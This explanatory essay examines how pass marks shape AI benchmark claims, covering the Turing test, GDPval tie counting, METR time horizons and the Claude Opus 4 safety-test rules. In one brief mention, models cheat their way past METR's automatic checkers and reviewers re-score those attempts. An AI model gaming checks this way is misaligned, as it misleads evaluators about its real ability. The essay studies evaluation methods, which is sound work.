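These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems attempted different kinds of problems. Astra's 2.9% comes from conjectures that Bloom picked as the hardest and most interesting he could find, while almost half of the integer sequences had no links or references in their encyclopedia entries, which suggests that few people had worked on them. A mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on a favourite conjecture would do best to find the row with the most similar problems and check what each attempt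 cost.

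## The Turing test and GDPval: how many judges must be persuaded

A computer can check a proof, but people have to judge whether a chatbot passes for a person or whether a sales plan is as good as a professional's. Developers then have to decide how many favourable verdicts justify a claim. The Turing test has had several pass marks. The score on GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI models with experienced professionals, depends heavily on how ties are counted.

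### From a forecast to a pass mark

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A questioner exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the questioner would guess wrong as often as before. This test has no fixed pass mark, because the standard depends on how often questioners guess wrong in the original game.

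The 30% pass mark comes from a forecast later in Turing's paper. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Organisers of later contests took the remaining 30% as the score a program needs to pass. But Turing was predicting how far computers would get by about 2000, not setting a pass mark. He also didn't say how many judges should take part, as Communications of the ACM points out.

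The 30% mark made headlines in June 2014, when University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had become the first to pass. Thirty judges at the Royal Society in London each held five pairs of five-minute typed conversations. In each pair, one conversation was with a person and the other with a program. Five programs competed, and Eugene convinced ten judges, or 33%, that it was human.

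If Eugene had fooled one fewer judge, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed, because the rule required more than 30%. Luck matters a lot with so few judges. A program that has a 25% chance of fooling each judge will fool at least ten out of thirty about 20% of the time. If five such programs compete and their results are independent, at least one of them will pass about two times in three.

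Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, was among the experts who disputed the announcement (Imperial's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*). Critics also complained that making the character a Ukrainian teenager masked odd replies (summarised in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test*, 2014). Vladimir Veselov, who created Eugene, had himself said the main idea was that a boy of that age can claim to know anything, and nobody is surprised when he doesn't.

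A bigger problem is that the 33% means little unless we know how the judges rated real people. If they had to pick the human in each pair, they were right about Eugene two thirds of the time, so they could usually tell it from a person. If they could call both human, Eugene's score should be compared with the share of judges who thought the people were human. The university's announcement doesn't say which options the judges had or how the people scored.

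### Choosing between a person and a program

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), questioners messaged a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. A questioner who can't tell them apart will pick the program half the time, so 50% is the natural pass mark. Gullible or suspicious questioners don't shift it, because anyone who picks the program must also reject a real person.

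When questioners meet one partner at a time, they can call everybody human or nobody. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier test of this kind, in which questioners judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. A perfect imitation would have scored 67%, so GPT-4 scored above 50% but fell 13 points short. For a rough conversion to paired games, suppose a questioner judges each partner independently at these same rates, picks the one who seemed human if only one did, and otherwise tosses a coin. GPT-4 would then win 43.5% of games.

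The 2025 study had 126 participants who were students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 who were online workers, recruited to replicate the student results. Together they played 1,023 games. The table applies both pass marks to the combined results and to Eugene's, on the assumption that the Reading judges had to choose one of each pair as the human.

| Program | Taken for the human | Above 30%? | Above 50%? |
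|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% | yes | no |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | yes | no |
| Eugene Goostman (2014) | 33% | yes | no |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | no | no |

Under Reading's rule, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 would have passed without any persona, and either would have fulfilled Turing's forecast, though late. ELIZA, a sixty-year-old chatbot that follows simple rules, won 20 of its 73 games against the online workers. Two more wins would have put it above 30% in that group. A mark that ELIZA can nearly reach is too low to support a claim that people can't tell a program from a person.

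For Jones and Bergen, a program passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This rule is easier to pass in a small test. At the usual 5% significance level, a program could pass with 11 wins in 30 games, or 37%, but would need about 47% in 1,000 games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of 76 games against the online workers, so the researchers counted it as indistinguishable from people in that group. It won 28% against the students and clearly failed.

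The researchers also applied a stricter rule, which required a win rate significantly above 50%. Only GPT-4.5 with the persona met it in both groups, winning 69% of its games among the students and 76% among the online workers. This result is more convincing because it can't come from having too few games to detect a difference.

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Without it, GPT-4.5 received the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the questioner that it was human. The researchers picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. They then tested it on new participants, so a lucky result in the earlier trials can't have inflated the 73%.

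The objection to Eugene's character applies here too, since terse replies from a teenager give a questioner little to go on. Jones and Bergen reply that hiding the program's oddities wouldn't be enough, because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This answers the charge that the result is a trick. But a typical game had only eight messages, 61% of the games included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The result therefore supports a claim about passing for a human stranger in a short chat. Longer conversations or expert questioners could give a different score.

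### Who gets the credit for a tie

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people on paid work rather than chat. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For a subset of 220 tasks, graders from the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. They ranked the AI's work as better than the expert's, equally good, or worse. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok's work sometimes mentioned Grok by name.

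OpenAI usually adds wins and ties together in its headline score. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) also gives the model's wins alone, so readers can work out the other scores.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Wins plus half the ties | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Share of ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |

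The first row measures whether the model's work is at least as good as the expert's, and the third measures whether it is better. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals". GPT-5.2 Thinking would fall 0.2 points short if that claim required winning more than half of the comparisons, but it would pass easily if the claim required more wins than losses (49.8% against 29.1%).

The tie rule also changes how much progress there seems to be. GPT-5.2 Thinking scores 32 points higher than GPT-5 on wins or ties but only 14 points higher on wins alone, so more than half of the headline gain came from ties. Counting ties shrinks the Pro version's lead over Thinking from 10 points to 3.

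Someone defending the professionals could use the same rule to say that "experts match or beat the model in half of all comparisons". That is as accurate as OpenAI's 70.9%, since experts won or tied 50.2% of their comparisons with GPT-5.2 Thinking. The two figures add up to 121% because both include the ties.

Splitting each tie equally avoids the double counting and makes 50% the mark for equal quality, as in the paired Turing test. For the other two rules, the mark depends on the share of ties, t. A model that wins exactly as often as it loses scores

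- wins or ties: (1 + t) / 2
- wins only: (1 − t) / 2

GPT-5.2 Thinking tied with human experts in 21.1% of comparisons. At that rate, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 60.6% on wins or ties and 39.4% on wins alone. GPT-5.2 Thinking is about 10 points above parity on either measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* shows an OpenAI chart that compares scores for wins or ties with a human-expert line at 50%. That line is too low unless there are no ties.

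OpenAI's table for GPT-5.2 also has a row labelled "no ties", which lists 61.0% for the Thinking version without showing the calculation. Excluding ties would give 63.1%, and the listed figure is closer to the result of counting each tie as half a win.

Later launch pages give less detail. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 83.0% and *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports 84.9%. Both figures combine wins and ties, and neither page gives the share of wins alone. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless ties made up over 69.8%. It is less certain that it won more than half, because ties above 34.9% would rule that out. Epoch AI, which republishes scores from the public GDPval leaderboard, shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Its chart is therefore comparable with an OpenAI launch page only when both use the same rule.

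### When equal is good enough

For a business that wants to save an expert's time, a tie is usually a success, because the expert's own version would be no better. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the saving for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. If w is the share of results the professional accepts, then

- expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

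In the GDPval data, experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 to review one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking worked more than 11 times as fast as the experts, which means at most 37 minutes per average task. If the review time stays the same, a professional who accepts only better work needs about 5.8 hours per task, and one who also accepts equally good work needs about 4.4, compared with 6.7 hours by hand. The combined rate of wins and ties is the appropriate figure for this decision.

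Many users would accept work that is worse than an expert's, as long as it is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison, and they rated about 29% of it unfit for use. GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, so about 18% of all its work was unfit. If the pass mark were "fit for use" and all its wins and ties were usable, GPT-5 would pass roughly 82% of the time, compared with 38.8% for "at least as good" and 35.5% for "better". The raters also considered about 3% of the losing work, or nearly 2% of all GPT-5's work, catastrophic, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis. None of the three scores separates these failures from harmless ones.

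### Counting verdicts or counting tasks

Each model in the original study produced three pieces of work per task, and three graders judged each piece. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the experts with 47.6% of its work. Patwardhan and colleagues write that models did so "in just over half the tasks", while OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1's figure as "just under half the tasks". The first phrase is probably a slip, but both could be true if one counted individual verdicts and the other counted the tasks on which most graders favoured the model.

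The table shows two invented models, with three graders for each of five tasks and no ties. The middle columns give the number of graders who preferred the model's work.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average over graders | Tasks won by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |

Model X wins three tasks narrowly and loses two completely, so it does better when only the majority on each task counts. Model Y does better when the votes are averaged, because its two unanimous wins count in full and it still gets one vote on each task it loses. With a pass mark of 50%, the scoring method determines which model "beats the experts".

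The average across graders is the chance that a randomly chosen professional will prefer the model's work. A company needs this figure if one client or manager will judge each document. A majority vote of three graders is more useful when they are trying to find a correct answer, because two can outvote one who makes a mistake.

GDPval's graders consider style and layout as well as accuracy, so they may disagree without either being mistaken. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a winner and the other declared a tie. Graders who picked every winner by tossing a coin, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time. Other professionals who re-examined GPT-5's losses preferred the model's version in 23% of them.

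A majority rule also needs a rule for ties. If one grader ranks the AI's work as better than the expert's, one as equal and one as worse, no verdict has a majority. Two of the three think it is at least as good but only one thinks it is better, so the model passes the task if equal rankings count in its favor and fails if they don't.

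## METR's time horizons: success half the time or four times in five

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes human professionals. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate. METR's main figure uses a rate of 50%, but it also publishes one for 80%. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

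### From timed professionals to a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks each result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. About four professionals make timed attempts at a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

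The model then makes six attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for attempts that got past the checking program by cheating, and re-score them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success, the curve is

- ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

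The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The number a reflects the model's general ability, and b sets how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. Write logit(q) for ln(q / (1 − q)). Putting q in place of p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

- log2(horizon at q) = log2(50% horizon) − logit(q) / b

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which is 2.45 halvings shorter. The logit, or log of the odds, is zero at 50% and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%. So b, the fall in the logit with each doubling of task length, is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565, and each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 0.57. Halving the task length from the 50% horizon to 69 minutes raises the chance of success to 64%, and halving it again to 34 minutes raises it to 76%.

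| Success rate demanded | Horizon on GPT-5's curve | Times shorter than at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 15 |
| 98% | 69 seconds | 119 |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 281 |

The last three rows only extend the curve, and METR doesn't publish horizons at those rates.

The shallower the curve, the more the time horizon depends on the choice of pass mark. METR's first time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, almost a fourteenfold difference.

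A 50% horizon could mean that the model always solves half the tasks of that length, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR says the actual pattern is in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Over six attempts, it therefore solved about 67% of those tasks at least once and about 33% every time. With an even chance on every task, those figures would have been 98% and 2%.

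### Twenty-seven hours, on new tasks

The margins of error are about as wide as the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who helped design the measure, wrote in a January 2026 METR note on its limits that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

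The interval was wider still for Opus 4.6. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was so high because METR had few very long tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results don't show at what length it would start to fail half the time.

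METR has tried to fix this by adding longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was soon too few, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May, it began warning there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR reported results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year, with a possible speed-up to four months in 2024.

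The 27 hours can't be compared directly with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, because the tasks changed. The change also makes it hard to judge a forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a top horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March called that forecast much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but the same models might have scored differently on the tasks Cotra had in mind. Measuring growth when the task set changes requires running old and new models on the same tasks.

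The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that need judgment. METR's staff considered none of the models' new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

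### Why METR uses 50%

METR made 50% its main mark because it can estimate that point most precisely. Suppose a tester has n different tasks of about the right length. The standard error of the horizon, counted in doublings, is then roughly

- 1 / (b × √(n × q × (1 − q)))

The error in an estimated time horizon is smallest when the horizon is set at a 50% success rate. It is 25% larger at 80% and five times as large at 99%, so a tester would need 25 times as many tasks to estimate the 99% horizon as precisely as the 50% one. The error grows because the curve of success rate against task length flattens near the top, where a small error in the measured success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

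METR takes the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought" and points out that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit its top and bottom independently. If a new model does better on long tasks and no better on short ones, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

Very easy tasks cause the reverse problem. A few failures on them flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested other reasonable curves. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to the same model, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon would fall by about two thirds.

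Nguyen and Fithian found a related weakness when they let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They found that for AI models, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which is within this range. If the finding holds for GPT-5, its success rate on 3-minute tasks would be only slightly higher than on 25-minute ones, and requiring slightly more than 80% success could cut its horizon to a few minutes.

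### What the number does not mean

METR warns on its own page against several common misreadings. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, and models usually finish much faster. The tasks are mostly about software, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The timed professionals started each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a developer can't lengthen a task by stringing small ones together.

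These warnings have had limited effect. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR counters that most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score, and that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work.

### Critics on tasks, people and real work

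*How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions from only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet had a published 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had solved no tasks between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

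Kwa accepts that the task set had become too small as models improved, and that the data can't support some of the finer comparisons people make with them. But Kwa argues that the chart was built to measure growth over several orders of magnitude, where a twofold error in one model's horizon matters little. That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't support headlines about which company's new model is 20% ahead.

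Time horizons depend even more on the subject of the tasks than on the number of tasks. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Developers can also train models on any kind of task that a program can grade, which may raise scores on METR's tasks more than it improves ordinary work.

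Another dispute concerns how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. If a professional gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than five hours, but METR's average leaves that attempt out. Including such failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

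METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Kwa adds that the most skilled engineers would have been faster than the people METR hired, which would make horizons shorter. The known biases therefore shift the horizons in opposite directions. They hardly affect the growth rate, since doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. This is hard to rule out because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

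The argument about reliability bears most directly on the choice of pass mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolates from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies internal 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

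OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) sounds far more impressive. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both descriptions can be right, because a model that succeeds almost half the time on tasks of a few hours may succeed four times in five only on tasks of 12 minutes. On real work, then, requiring a 50% success rate instead of 80% may lengthen the horizon by a factor of ten or more.

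Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so they aren't METR measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks in the companies' records may be impossible. This could matter a lot at the 80% mark. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Even so, METR agrees with the main point that models do worse on messy work. It found that their performance dropped substantially when scoring covered the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks alone. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

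### What 99% would take

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 tasks without a failure, so a smaller set would often miss the failures. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't reveal the unusual kinds of task that the model fails. If each range covered one doubling in length, METR would need 17 ranges to get from one second to 30 hours, or about 5,100 tasks, compared with 228 in the set it used for most of 2026.

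Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of mistakes. If three of 228 tasks were broken, even a flawless model would succeed on only 98.7% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Many of the tasks would have to be very short too, and METR says short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on.

METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. Under the formula, this would be true if every model had the same slope b. The horizons at any two pass marks would then be a fixed number of doublings apart, so they would all grow at the same rate, and the stricter ones would reach any given length later. With GPT-5's slope and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would reach it about 29 months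 after the 50% horizon.

But the slope may be changing. Between GPT-5 and the first figures for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled 2.7 times and the 80% horizon only 1.3 times. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and later corrected the second, so this is weak evidence that reliability is falling behind. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, but that such an error would shift forecasts by no more than about a year. It also finds that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. Predicting when models will reach a 99% horizon of one working day therefore depends on the future growth rate and the shape of the success curve near the top, and the data don't determine either.

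### One success or nearly every one

An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, and so can use a model on tasks well beyond its 50% horizon. Neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon is therefore a safety limit. On GPT-5's curve, the 10% horizon is 34 hours, fifteen times the 50% horizon. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice the model would fail some tasks every time, but the attacker can find out which by trying, unless a failed attempt reveals the attack.

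The low end of the curve is as uncertain as the high end. None of METR's tasks took people more than 30 hours when Barry wrote in March, so a horizon of 34 hours lies outside the data. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability would learn more by running the model many times on tasks that resemble the harmful act and checking whether any attempt succeeds.

Unsupervised work requires a high success rate. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks has about a 1% chance of completing twenty in a row, while one that succeeds on 99% has an 82% chance. Kwa writes that some tasks are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are damaging and hard to spot. On GPT-5's curve, that limits the agent to tasks that take a person about a minute. But a model that succeeds half the time may already be worth using on tasks that take a person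 two hours, if good tests catch its failures.

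## Claude Opus 4's system card: many pass rules in one safety assessment

METR fits the same kind of curve to every model it tests, but Anthropic used a different pass rule for almost every test in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Some rules were based on the model's average run and others on its best, and one required human-level results on four tasks at once. Anthropic stated most of these rules beside the results in its system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. The model is long out of date, but the card is still useful because readers can work out what conclusions other rules would have led to.

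### Thresholds meant to rule danger out

At the time, Anthropic's policy tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological or similar weapons. It needed ASL-4 safeguards if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. A separate ASL-4 threshold for AI research would be met if the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

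Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with ASL-2 safeguards. It called the stronger safeguards precautionary because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but hadn't established that it had. It ruled out ASL-4 for both models.

Most of the tests were therefore rule-out tests. Anthropic contrasts them with "rule-in" tests, which aim to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they require consistent success and usually involve trials with people.

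A score below the mark didn't always reassure Anthropic. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the available points, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, yet it judged 2.53 too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable with such small groups, because the ratio would have been 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%.

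### The rules, test by test

The table covers eight results for Opus 4. SWE-bench consists of real software bugs, and the assessment used the 42 that would take an engineer more than an hour. In the deduplication test, the model writes a program that removes near-identical lines from a file. Two other tasks are speeding up the training of a small language model and training a simulated four-legged robot. LAB-Bench is a multiple-choice test of laboratory biology. The cyber challenges are security exercises, and the two virology tasks are long and involve multiple steps.

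| Test | Rule | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, hard subset | Average of 10 runs | Over half of 42 problems | 16.6 problems | Below |
| Data deduplication | Share of trials that score at least 80% | 20% of trials | 15 of 46 trials (33%) | Above |
| Language-model training | Average speed-up | 4 times | 2.99 times | Below |
| Robot locomotion | No rule given for combining runs | Score of 1 | Best run 1.25, most well below | Generally below |
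| LAB-Bench | Human level on every task | 4 of 4 tasks | 3 of 4 tasks | Below |
| Cyber challenges | At least one success in 30 attempts | None | 31 of 58 challenges | No catastrophic risk, by judgement |
| Virology task 1 | Best of 5 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | Above the upper mark |
| Virology task 2 | At least one success in 5, highest score across snapshots | Same | 72% | Between the marks |

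The published results mostly describe the final model, but the people who set its safety level saw all the scores from snapshots taken during training.

Changing the rule would reverse several of these verdicts.

| Test | Verdict in the card | Other rule | Verdict under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data deduplication | Above | The median trial must reach 80% | Below (76.2%) |
| Language-model training | Below | Best run | Above |
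| Robot locomotion | Generally below | Best run | Above |
| LAB-Bench | Below | Three tasks of four, or any one | Above |
| Both virology tasks | One above, one between | Both must exceed 80% | Between |

The card gives only limits for the other tests. Opus 4 solved 166 of its 420 attempts at the SWE-bench problems. Those successes could come from anywhere between 17 and all 42 problems, so the card doesn't show whether Opus 4 solved more than half of them at least once. Opus 4 can't have solved more than 16 of them every time.

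The cyber results leave the average success rate on single attempts even less certain. A challenge that Opus 4 solved once in 30 attempts counts the same as one it solved 30 times, so the average could be anywhere between 1.8% and 53%. In the second virology task, if each part is graded pass or fail, a score of 72% with five attempts fits a single-attempt average from 22% to 72%. An average in the lower half of that range would be under the 50% mark for ruling the danger out.

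Opus 4's best of five attempts at the first virology task scored three points above the upper mark of 80%. The best of five results is typically 1.16 standard deviations above the average if results follow a bell curve. Opus 4's average score was therefore probably below 80% if the standard deviation between attempts was more than about 2.6 points.

A model can also pass by luck when a rule counts trials. Sonnet 4 passed the deduplication mark with 8 successes in 29 trials, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would do at least that well about one time in five. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, which is much less likely to be luck.

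After both models passed the deduplication mark, Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It said the same of a virology knowledge test on which even its previous model had beaten the average expert. This is consistent with how rule-out tests work, because failing to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists. But if a developer retires a test as soon as a model passes it, the results can only be used to reassure people, and the developer needs harder tests ready to replace it.

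### All four tasks, or any one run

Requiring human-level results on all four LAB-Bench tasks makes the assessment less likely to flag a model. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of reaching the mark on each task, independently. It has a 99.8% chance of reaching the mark on at least one task, but only a 41% chance of reaching it on all four. Adding a fifth such task would lower the chance of reaching the mark on every task to 33%, so a tester could make a model look safer just by adding tasks.

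Counting any run above the mark has the opposite effect. If a model's runs cross the mark 5% of the time, at least one will cross it in 40% of tests with ten runs and in 79% of tests with thirty. The number of runs therefore needs to be fixed beforehand, because a tester who does more runs is more likely to raise an alarm about the same model.

Whether the pass rule should require high scores on all the tested skills or any one of them depends on how a harmful project would use those skills. If the project needs four skills and the user has none of them, a model that lacks one can't complete the project. If any one of the skills would remove the main obstacle, a single high score is enough to worry about. Opus 4 fell short on LAB-Bench only in interpreting figures, which a user with a science degree may be able to do unaided. Anthropic also ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools.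 The shortfall on figures is therefore weak reassurance, and Anthropic didn't rely on it to rule out ASL-3.

A low best score is much stronger evidence. In one test, models had to write software that would help a weaker model play a text-based game, and the threshold was 0.9. Opus 4's best score was 0.625, so it was below the threshold even under the rule most likely to cause concern. On language-model training, its average was below the threshold but its best run was above it, so the model could sometimes do what the test was meant to rule out.

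### A mean of 0.45 or a best of 0.81

Anthropic explained its choice of pass rule most fully for a set of "creative biology" questions written by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The questions were about engineering harmless organisms and served as a weak proxy for the knowledge needed to develop new weapons. The test had no fixed pass mark. Anthropic treated a score close to that of its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as weak evidence that the danger hadn't grown.

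Opus 4's mean score was 0.45, plus or minus 0.08, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.37 for Sonnet 4. Answers to the same question varied a lot. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.74. Anthropic considered the mean more faithful because the answers are hard to verify, so an adversary couldn't tell which were correct.

The objection to the 0.81 score is sound, because only someone who already has the answer key can reach it, just as Codex-S needed the scoring tests to reach 77.5% on its "best of 100". But users won't necessarily all get the mean score.

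In an invented set of 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, the model always answers 36 correctly, answers another 45 correctly one time in five, and never answers the other 19 correctly. Its mean score is 45%, because those 45 questions add nine correct answers on average to the 36. Its best-of-30 score is 81%, because 30 tries nearly always include a correct answer to each of those 45 questions. Many other patterns would fit Anthropic's two figures equally well, but this one makes it easy to see what different users could achieve.

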